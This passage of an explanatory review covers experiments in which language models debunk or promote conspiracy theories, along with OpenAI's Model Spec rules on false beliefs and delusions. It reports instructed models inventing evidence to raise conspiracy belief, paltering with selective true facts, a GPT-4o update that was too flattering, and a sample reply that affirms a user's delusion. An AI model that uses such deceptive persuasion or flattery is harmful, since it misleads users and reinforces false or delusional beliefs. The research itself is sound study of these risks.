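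Neither change made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, or 12 per cent, across the groups. Participants who had no conspiracy theory to offer discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and those beliefs fell by 5 points. The experiment had no control conversation, so regression to the mean may account for part of both falls. It should, however, affect ratings under both labels equally.

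The researchers never said the expert was human. When they asked for comments at the end, 45 per cent of the people in the expert group used words that showed they thought the expert was human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Slightly more people dropped out when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5 per cent against 42.7). The result also held when the researchers assumed none of those who left had changed their minds.

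Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. This figure covers six possible effects together: the label, the writing style, and four combinations of them with each other and with the type of belief. If each of the six contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be only about nine to one, which is still respectable and similar to the ratios in the ablation experiment. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, quotes Boissin's warning that the source may still matter elsewhere, although it did not limit the effect in this setting.

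A later experiment found that the source did matter. The model lowered belief more when people thought it was human, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* studied 554 British and American participants with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Compared with a chat about the fire service, discussing a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with the model lowered belief by 7.9 points when people thought it was an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

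The size of this gap is doubtful. The researchers excluded 87 people who were told their partner was human but doubted it, roughly a third of that group. Suspicious people may well be harder to persuade, and the researchers did not remove similar people from the AI group. If those 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, including them would shrink the advantage of the human label from about 6 points to about 2. The researchers had also rewritten the model's replies to sound human under both labels. This made the replies less polite, and they may have seemed odd coming from an AI.

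Even so, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* and the experiment by Boissin and colleagues both found that people did not need to think they were talking to a machine for the conversation to reduce their conspiracy beliefs. Deference to machines therefore can't explain most of the effect, and a human with the same facts might do as well.

Distrust of AI can still reduce the effect. Costello and colleagues combined their GPT-5.2 experiment with the two from 2024, which gave them 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand on a seven-step scale. The conversation lowered belief by about 2 points more for each step up in trust.

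That is a correlation, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, therefore tested the effect of trust in a randomized experiment. They had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. Some, chosen at random, first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

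The strongest warning made the fall in agreement with the misconception 28 per cent smaller (interval 16 to 40 per cent), so most of the effect remained. People who read the warning also wrote more and argued more, so they were still engaged. These were economic misconceptions, not conspiracy beliefs, but the result fits the correlation: trust makes factual arguments more effective, and people who lack it still respond to them.

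### Which believers changed more

Costello and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made people easier or harder to persuade. The table shows how much more belief fell after the factual conversation than after the control conversation, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each characteristic. The results for trust come from three experiments combined, those for open-minded thinking come from the first experiment of 2024, and the rest come from the GPT-5.2 experiment.

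| Characteristic | Effect in points, low scorers | Effect in points, high scorers | Evidence of a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 10.8 | 17.5 | Strong |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 12.3 | 19.8 | Moderate |
| Friends and family share the belief | 14.3 | 10.7 | Not significant |
| The belief is personally important | 15.8 | 11.0 | Not significant here |
| Has often met arguments against the belief | 13.8 | 12.4 | Not significant |
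| Found those arguments weak | 16.4 | 9.4 | Weak |

The conversation reduced belief in every row, which counts against the view that committed believers can't respond to evidence. Commitment may still make a difference. Relatives and friends who share a belief give a person a social reason to keep it, as the signalling account in the earlier literature would predict. Among the quarter of participants with the most support from people close to them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control did, compared with about 13 points for participants as a whole. This gap could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference.

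Social support also seemed to weaken the single message more than the conversation. The message's effect was 13.3 points for people with little support and 6.0 for people with a lot, a difference that was significant before correction for the number of tests. Perhaps people whose friends agree with them have more objections ready, which only a conversation can answer. This is a guess, because this difference between the formats was not itself significant.

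Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them. People who scored higher on it changed their beliefs more, as would be expected if they were responding to evidence. But the researchers measured it about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded. That explanation is less likely because average scores were nearly the same in the debunking and control groups.

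People who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as those who hadn't. This would be surprising if the model were repeating familiar arguments. It makes more sense if most of the arguments people had heard before were generic, or if none addressed the point that mattered to them. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the model's arguments were new to them, which would have been a better test.

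All of these comparisons deserve some caution, because the researchers made many of them after seeing the data. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, only one difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The conversation was almost twice as effective for women as for men. Nobody had predicted this difference, and it did not appear in the other three experiments.

### Facts in political persuasion

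Research on political persuasion also suggests that factual claims help make these conversations persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the most effective training and instructions worked by getting the models to use more information. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where AI canvassers became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from making factual claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also made their claims less accurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model with different instructions can use the same kind of conversation to promote a conspiracy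 theory.

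## The same method used to spread conspiracy beliefs, 2026

In the debunking experiments, the model nearly always argued for the position the facts supported, so the results can't show whether people responded to the truth of its arguments or would have accepted any detailed, confident argument. David Rand, a co-author of the 2024 article, took the first view, telling The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most are so implausible that the truth makes more sense once people hear it. If he is right, it should be harder for a model to talk people into a conspiracy theory than out of one.

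*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, first circulated in January 2026, reports experiments that tested whether dialogue with language models can also spread conspiracy beliefs. A July revision added a fourth experiment and changed the title to *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Costello led the work, and his co-authors included Pennycook and Rand. The four experiments included 3,996 American adults.

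### Undecided participants

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. GPT-4o checked that they were undecided, and the researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75. The average rating in the first experiment was 55. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory.

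The researchers chose undecided people so that they could compare promotion and debunking fairly. A firm believer who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, and a firm sceptic has almost no belief to lose. Testing promotion on sceptics and debunking on believers would have avoided that problem, but the two groups differ in many ways that could affect how easily they change their minds.

No group had an unrelated conversation. The researchers mainly wanted to compare the two directions, so each group served as the comparison for the other. Regression to the mean is less of a worry here than in the 2024 experiment. Someone whose rating varies between 20 and 40 gets in only when it is on the high side and will tend to drift back down, while someone who varies between 70 and 90 gets in only when it is on the low side and will tend to drift back up, so the two drifts should partly cancel out.

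The researchers used a variant of GPT-4o without its safeguards in the first experiment and the standard version in the second. In both, they allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. The fourth experiment used newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence. The table leaves out the third experiment, which tested an instruction to be accurate, and GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

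| Experiment | Model | People | Rise when the model argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o | 1,092 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Second | GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Fourth | Claude Opus 4.6 | About a quarter of 1,272 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Fourth | Gemini 3 Pro | About a quarter of 1,272 | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Fourth | Grok 4 | About a quarter of 1,272 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

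In the first two experiments, the model raised conspiracy beliefs by about as much as it lowered them. One participant initially rated their belief at 49 for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model described classified documents and laboratory tests that had found metals in the air, and the participant's rating rose to 99. The consent form had warned participants that some of the information might be inaccurate.

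The standard version of GPT-4o was as willing to promote conspiracy theories as the version without safeguards, and about as persuasive.

Without a control group, it is uncertain exactly how much the model raised ratings in one group and lowered them in the other. If ratings in the first experiment would have fallen by 2 points without any argument, the real effects were nearer 16 points up and 10 points down. But a drift like that can't explain the 26-point gap between the two groups, so the model clearly had a large effect overall.

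Large changes of mind were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 8 per cent of the promoting group. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage in large changes of mind. But the rating scale could explain some of the difference. Anyone who started at 40 or above had room to fall by 40 points, while only people who started at 60 or below had room to rise that far. The average starting rating was 55, so more participants probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

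### The promoting model got better ratings

Participants in the first experiment rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). They also said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10) and was more collaborative. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion (0.51 against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). Participants rated the two models as about equally unbiased. The second experiment had similar results.

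The researchers suggest that participants liked the promoting model partly because it agreed with them. Participants had all picked a theory they found at least somewhat credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement. The July revision is inconsistent about which model people preferred. One sentence gives the debunking model higher ratings across all four experiments, but the discussion still describes a preference for the promoting model. That preference is clearest in the first two experiments, where it gives developers a reason not to treat user approval as a sign of accuracy.

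### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. It debunked conspiracy beliefs about as well as before, but became much less effective at promoting them.

This happened for two reasons. First, the model did not promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Second, when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of what standard GPT-4o had achieved without the instruction.

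These figures imply that promotion raised belief by 4 or 5 points on average, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from the model changing sides. The researchers, however, attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides.

The researchers compared separate experiments here, so they did not randomly assign participants to a model with or without the instruction. Participants in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, but age is unlikely to explain the result because debunking was about as effective in both.

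### Misleading people with true statements

The accuracy instruction did not stop promotion entirely, because a model can mislead people using only true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, it could tell someone that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk and badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. If it leaves out the surviving television copies and the moon rocks that scientists have studied for decades, the person may conclude that NASA had something to hide.

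*JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models distort facts to serve a goal, draws on earlier research into such distortion. Speakers can mislead through which facts they emphasise, the order they present them in, and how precisely they state numbers.

An automated fact-checker scored 95,707 claims from the first three experiments and rated most of the promoting models' claims accurate. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The first two figures are close to the averages for all promoting conversations, so the model could persuade people without making many false claims.

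The fourth experiment also suggests that invented facts added little to the models' persuasiveness. About 41 per cent of the claims Claude made in favour of the theories were false, compared with 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini, yet Claude raised belief the most and Gemini the least. This doesn't prove that false claims don't help persuade people, because the models differed in other ways and the conversations weren't all about the same theories. But a developer who only checks individual claims would miss much of the problem.

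### A model that mostly refused

In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the same instructions as the other three models but behaved very differently. When told to promote a theory, it did so in only 21 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and declined to take part in most of the rest. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims in these conversations were false.

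As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among people whom GPT-5.2 was told to persuade that a theory was true, which shows that a capable model can resist this kind of misuse. The other models tested followed the researchers' instructions in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. They did not publish the posts. After debunking, the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

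Promotion had much less influence on what people would post. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after talking to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and 4.1 after Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The researchers think people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation.

Few participants told the researchers that they would share the message from the model promoting the conspiracy, which is some evidence that they weren't merely going along with the model. Agreeable participants would shift their ratings equally in both directions, as these did, but they should also have said they would share the message. They may still have been agreeable about a private rating and more guarded about a post in their own name.

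### Correcting the false claims

To avoid leaving participants with false beliefs, the researchers told everyone in the promoting groups that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. Each person then had a second conversation with GPT-4o, which read the transcript of the first and rebutted the false claims in it.

In the first experiment, belief dropped by 17.7 points during this correction and ended about 4 to 6 points below where it had started. In the second, it dropped by 14.6 points and ended about 3 points below where it had started.

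The correction more than reversed the effect of promotion, but the first conversation may still have had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, people with whom the model argued against the theory from the start ended 12 points below their initial level of belief. Those it first misled and then corrected ended 6 to 8 points higher than that group. The comparison is rough because the corrective conversation addressed particular false claims rather than the whole case for the theory.

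The conditions were also unusually favourable to correction, which came within minutes and after an explicit admission that the AI might have lied. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such warning and may discuss the theory with friends for weeks before hearing a good rebuttal. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long either the promoted belief or the correction would have lasted.

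In the fourth experiment, people in the debunking groups also had the corrective conversation. Rebutting false claims removed the effect of promotion but not the effect of debunking, which is some of the better evidence in the four experiments that truth has an advantage. However, GPT-4o did the checking in both cases, so the advantage depends on a reliable checker.

### Responding to what looks like evidence

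The earlier experiments with GPT-4 showed that debunking loses most of its effect when the model can't use facts or reasoning. The promotion experiments suggest that the model's claims only have to look like facts. Participants could not check a supposed laboratory report during a five-minute conversation, so an invented report could be as persuasive as a real one. The researchers call the process "truth-blind". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this with work on other subjects. It found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which can be false, predicted how persuasive it was, whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

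People may therefore respond to reasons without reliably moving toward the truth. Their response is still evidence against the view that facts and arguments have no effect on conspiracy beliefs. It is weaker evidence than the debunking results, because undecided people may have had little emotional stake in their theories. If people do not reliably move toward the truth, a fall in belief does not by itself show that they recognised a better argument.

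The researchers did not test this reading with a model that promoted conspiracy beliefs but was forbidden to use facts. Some of the rise in belief may have come from the model confidently agreeing with something participants already half believed.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the model was promoting a conspiracy belief or debunking it. Across the four experiments, the gap between the effects of promotion and debunking was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

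### Does truth have any advantage?

Defenders of the more hopeful view can reply that the first two experiments gave the promoting model an unusual freedom to lie. Developers ordinarily want their models to be accurate, and, as Rand told New Atlas, the best-known conspiracy theories have attracted a great deal of counterevidence. These defenders would therefore expect debunking to be more persuasive than promotion when both have to use real facts.

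The third experiment supports this only weakly. In conversations where the model would argue either side, debunking moved belief 3.1 points further than promotion, with an interval from 0.06 to 6.1. Across all conversations the advantage was larger, perhaps 8 points, mainly because the model sometimes ignored its instructions and argued for the truth. Much of the advantage therefore came from the model's behaviour rather than from participants' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

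The amount of counterevidence doesn't predict the results well either. Costello and colleagues found smaller debunking effects after the two shootings, when few facts were available. But in the first promotion experiment, debunking changed belief more than promotion did on some well-documented subjects and less on others. For the theory that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, debunking lowered belief by 26 points and promotion raised it by 19. For theories about manipulated American elections, debunking lowered belief by 5.6 points, which was not statistically significant, while promotion raised it by 13.6. Each result comes from about 50 people, so neither is precise.

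In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argue for the right or wrong answer to puzzles such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth shrunk to the same size. When the model disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 71 per cent if it was wrong. That comparison excluded conversations in which the model's earlier record could have given the answer away.

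The advantage for truth was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50 per cent confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90 per cent confident. Zero on this confidence scale means undecided, so 50 per cent confidence would correspond to a belief rating of 25 or 75. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments started between those two ratings, where Jones and colleagues would predict almost no advantage.

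Most of the difference came from people who were confident and right. The model's estimated chance of misleading people who were right fell from 82 per cent when they were 50 per cent confident to 60 per cent when they were 90 per cent confident. Its estimated chance of correcting people who were wrong fell only from 83 to 77 per cent. If conspiracy theories work the same way, someone who firmly rejects the claim that the moon landings were faked should be harder to mislead than someone who is undecided, while a firm believer might still listen to a correction. But conspiracy believers may be more stubborn, because their friendships or identity can depend on the belief in a way that they rarely depend on the answer to a puzzle about billiard balls.

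In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. People chose the answer Claude argued for 89 per cent of the time when it was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because many people would have chosen correctly without any help. If 71 per cent would have done so, Claude changed the result by about 17 percentage points in each direction.

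Even the advantage that Jones and colleagues found may come from the models rather than from the truth of what they argued. Whenever a model argued for the right answer, that was also the answer it would have given if asked neutrally, so models may just argue better for answers they already tend to give. If so, a developer could remove the advantage by training a model to favour a falsehood, and users might not notice. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, people followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had always been right.

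## What OpenAI's Model Spec has said about false and delusional beliefs, 2024 to 2026

In the promotion experiments, a few lines of instructions usually determined whether a model weakened or strengthened a conspiracy belief. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the general instructions the company wants its models to follow. OpenAI published the first version on 8 May 2024, about two months after the last debunking conversations in that year's experiments, and has revised it several times since.

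OpenAI's models do not always follow the Model Spec. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) said it meant the text to guide the people who produce training data and had not yet used it in that form.

### The flat-Earth example of 2024

The first version included a rule called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model was to "aim to inform, not influence", while making users feel heard and respected. OpenAI expected the rule to conflict with presenting the facts only in extreme cases. In those cases, the model should still present the facts but acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want.

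OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates the rule with a user who thinks the Earth is flat. When the user first brings it up, the ideal reply is that some people believe this but scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, followed by "Why do you ask?" When the user then insists that the Earth is flat, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and "I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI marked as worse a reply in which the model apologised, refused to endorse the claim and called it a misconception that goes against well-established evidence.

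The first ideal reply is a mild form of factual challenge, which means saying that a belief is false or unsupported and giving counterevidence. It is mild because the model reports what scientists think but gives none of their reasons, such as the curved shadow the Earth casts on the moon during an eclipse. The second reply is a nearly pure example of gentle non-engagement, because the model acknowledges the user's right to a belief and drops the subject.

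The reply that OpenAI rejected contains no specific evidence either, so the example doesn't compare a kind reply with an informative one. OpenAI may have objected mainly to its scolding tone. Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI wrote that refusals should "never be preachy".

In the announcement, OpenAI said it was especially interested in feedback on this rule because it raised questions about a model's responsibility "to avoid reinforcing misinformation" and about how to determine what is factual.

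A separate rule on objectivity gave facts more weight. Under it, the model was supposed to rely on evidence, explain how much support each view has, and avoid overemphasising views with little support. But the rule also barred any "agenda to change the user's perspective", so a model that followed both rules would mention the scientific consensus and not argue the point further.

The first version of the Model Spec had no rule about delusions. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wanted the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis contacts where appropriate.

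### Seeking the truth together

In February 2025, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec and put its guidance on disputed claims under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the model should not steer users with an agenda and should be objective by default, but should also clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. This gave the model more room to disagree with users than the flat-Earth example had.

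OpenAI (2025) developed the idea in the version of 27 October 2025, which forbade the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI thus recognized that avoiding a subject can influence a user, as arguing about it can.

Under the objectivity rule in that version, the model should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI's example of a factual question is now "Is the Earth flat?" On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the main considerations without taking a stance. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer clearly and avoid false neutrality.

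The Model Spec kept part of its 2024 rule. The model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user".

OpenAI also included a rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If a user states an opinion, the model may empathise with their reasons, but it should not change its own position just to agree.

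Models do not always follow such a rule. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI soon withdrew the update because it made the model too flattering.

In another example in the October 2025 version, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The approved reply argues for taxes. OpenAI marked the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation, although it had recommended almost the same response to the flat-Earth believer in 2024. The two examples are compatible because the user who wrote about taxes had asked for an argument and the flat-Earth believer had not. The later example shows that OpenAI does not object to persuasion when the user wants it.

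### Delusions and mania

On the same date, OpenAI extended its rule on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people may hardly sleep and make reckless decisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the aim is to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. Earlier that month, with guidance from mental health experts, the company had updated one of ChatGPT's models to recognise distress more reliably.

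Under the new rule, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing or building on an unfounded belief that could cause distress. It should also look for signs of delusions or mania and respond to them with care.

OpenAI gave this rule root authority, the highest level, which neither developers nor users can override. The rules on objectivity and sycophancy have only user-level authority, so an explicit instruction can override them. For example, a user can ask for the best case that NASA faked the moon landing. But a user who seems ill should not be able to get the model to confirm that television presenters are spying on them, however they word the request.

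The rule prohibits the model from agreeing with a delusion, but neither requires nor forbids contesting it. OpenAI's examples show more clearly what the company wants.

In one example, a user who shows no sign of distress writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges that the user seems to have noticed a strong link, then explains that minds sometimes create patterns that feel meaningful but may be coincidences. It asks whether there were times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related to what the user was thinking.

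This reply uses guided questioning. If the newscasters were reading the user's thoughts and repeating them on air, mismatches should be rare, so by asking about mismatches, the model invites the user to test the belief against their own experience. It also suggests coincidence as an explanation, which goes slightly beyond pure guided questioning, but it gives no specific evidence about newscasters or television. The reply is polite and tentative, but it still addresses the belief.

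OpenAI contrasted this with a reply that violates the rule, in which the model agrees that the newscasters seem to pick up on the user's thoughts, calls the match uncanny and asks whether it happens more at certain times or with specific channels. Both replies are friendly and end by inviting the user to think further, so a warm tone and an open question are not enough to satisfy the rule. In the approved reply the model asks for cases that don't fit the belief, while in the other it takes the belief for granted and asks for more detail.

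In the other newscaster example, the user says the experience is starting to cause stress and asks why the newscasters may be targeting them. The approved reply expresses sympathy and declines to explain the targeting. It says that such experiences can be a symptom some people notice under stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. It also gives crisis line contact details in case the user feels unsafe or is thinking about self-harm.

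In this reply, the model gently acknowledges the feeling but mostly avoids engaging with the belief, offering no counterevidence and asking no questions about it. It does challenge the belief indirectly, because calling the experience a possible symptom implies that the newscasters may not be doing anything.

OpenAI also reused the questioning reply from the calmer conversation, word for word, and rated it as having "minor issues", saying that it fails to respond to signs of distress. OpenAI did not object to the questions themselves, and it gave no example of a reply that both comforts the user and asks these questions. In the reply it marked as a violation, the model confirms that the user is being targeted, suggests that this is done with hidden microphones and satellites, and advises the user to stay alert.

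In another example, about mania, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the model mentions the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, recommends rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or a trusted person. It does not discuss the truths. Searching for cheap flights would be a violation.

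The table classifies the main replies from both versions.

| User's message | Reply | OpenAI's rating | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat (2024) | Scientists disagree; why do you ask? | Ideal | Mild factual challenge |
| The user insists (2024) | Everyone is entitled to their beliefs | Ideal | Gentle non-engagement |
| Newscasters read my thoughts (2025) | It may be coincidence; have there been mismatches? | Compliant | Guided questioning |
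| Newscasters are targeting me and I am stressed (2025) | Sympathy, stress as a possible cause, sources of help | Compliant | Mostly gentle non-engagement |
| The same stressed message (2025) | It may be coincidence; have there been mismatches? | Minor issues | Guided questioning |
| Either newscaster message (2025) | The newscasters really are doing it | Violation | Agreement |

In these examples, OpenAI never recommended replying as GPT-4 Turbo did in the debunking experiments, with detailed evidence against the person's own reasons for believing.

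### A conspiracy claim with no sign of illness

OpenAI has no separate rule for conspiracy theories, so its general rules on facts and honesty apply. The newscaster examples are a poor guide to answering people who tell a chatbot that NASA faked the moon landings, because most of them are not describing a symptom of mental illness.

Whether astronauts landed on the moon is a factual question. Under the objectivity rule, the model should answer it with evidence, and under the sycophancy rule, it should give someone who believes the landings were faked the same facts as anyone else. Under the honesty rule, the model should also not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, which OpenAI calls lying by omission. Replying only that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

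OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty supports the same conclusion. It ranks a confident right answer first, a hedged right answer second, no answer third and wrong answers last. The model can answer confidently about the moon landing. In the first days after a shooting, it may have to hedge, but OpenAI would still prefer a hedged right answer to no answer.

The default is therefore to challenge the belief with facts without trying to persuade the user to abandon it. The model can say that the theory has no good evidence behind it and explain why the flag moved. OpenAI doesn't define where explaining ends and persuading begins. If the user replies that the radiation belts would have killed the crew, an accurate answer is more information, but it is also another argument against the belief. The 2025 version has no example like the second flat-Earth exchange to show what the model should do when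 a user keeps insisting.

Users and developers can remove the restraint. If a user writes "change my mind", the model should really try to, and a developer can build a chatbot that argues for a particular view. A debunking service like the one in the 2024 experiments would fit these rules.

The same freedom could help someone who wants to promote a conspiracy theory. OpenAI wants its models to present arguments from across the spectrum of opinion when asked, and to follow developers' instructions "without trying to police the truth". OpenAI warns that using their output to mislead people may break its separate usage policies. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories in the 2026 experiments, so it seems to have been stricter than these passages require.

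Which rules apply to a frightened conspiracy believer is less clear. Suppose a user can't sleep because they are convinced that a secret group is poisoning the city's water. This may not be a delusion, but it is an ungrounded belief causing distress, so the root-level rule seems to apply. That rule does not prevent the model from giving evidence that the water is safe, and the objectivity rule would favour doing so. But the approved reply to the distressed user in the newscaster example contains no evidence, and a model that copied it might leave out facts that could reassure this person.

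### Changes in 2026

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI pledged never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

On 18 August, OpenAI updated the specification again to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to the release notes. For example, the question "How did NASA fake the moon landing?" falsely assumes that NASA faked it. The notes do not quote the new wording, but given its subject, it probably applies to many questions from conspiracy believers.

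OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices last updated on 17 November, lists no later version. OpenAI reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

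Objectivity remains the default, which is what matters most for conspiracy beliefs. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept this standard when it cut the style guidance. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, a user who sounds convinced that the moon landings were a hoax has not asked for an answer that assumes they were. The October 2025 version already required an explicit instruction to set objectivity aside.

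OpenAI's notice mentions no change to the rule on delusions or to the newscaster examples. This is only weak evidence that their wording stayed the same, because a short notice may leave out some edits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He found the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, fundamentally unchanged.

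OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### How many users are affected, and what OpenAI measures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions.

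The estimate is based on signs in conversations, not on diagnoses. It misses people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT, and it may include novelists, worried relatives or people who are joking. Small errors can also distort an estimate of something so rare. If a detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent.

Even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be far below the share of Americans who have called global warming a hoax. Probably many more of a model's users have an ordinary conspiracy belief than have a delusion, although one message may not always be enough to tell the two apart.

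OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the specification. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI gives a model a test prompt and has a second model, the grader, judge whether the reply complies. The grader also receives a short note, written for that prompt, on what matters most. In one test, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The ideal response described in the note is one haiku and nothing else. OpenAI found that these notes made the grading more accurate, even though the specification should be enough in theory.

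Such a test measures whether a reply follows the rules, not how it affects the user. If the prompt came from a user who thinks newscasters read their thoughts, the grader could check whether the model had avoided agreeing and had responded to any distress, but not whether the user later felt calmer, sought help or became less sure of the belief. The debunking experiments measured changes in belief directly, but in survey participants from the general public, not people recruited for having delusions.

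## Whether the findings tell against gentle non-engagement

In the debunking experiments, belief fell when the model gave people facts and barely moved when it didn't. This seems to count against gentle non-engagement, the kind of reply that acknowledges the person and leaves the belief alone. Someone who wants OpenAI to stop recommending such replies could argue from four premises:

1. Replies with counterevidence reduce false beliefs more than replies without it.
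2. The users whom OpenAI's rules cover resemble the people in the experiments.
3. The rules keep counterevidence from those users.
4. The costs of challenging those users do not outweigh the gain.

All four would have to be true of the same users, and they don't seem to be. A person who thinks NASA faked the moon landing resembles the participants, but under OpenAI's rules the model should already give that person the facts. The rules come closest to withholding facts when a user is distressed and has delusions, and the debunking experiments did not study such people.

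### Facts compared with silence

There is good evidence that facts help reduce conspiracy beliefs, but nobody has directly compared a factual challenge with gentle non-engagement. Costello and colleagues did test a model barred from using facts, but it still told people they were wrong.

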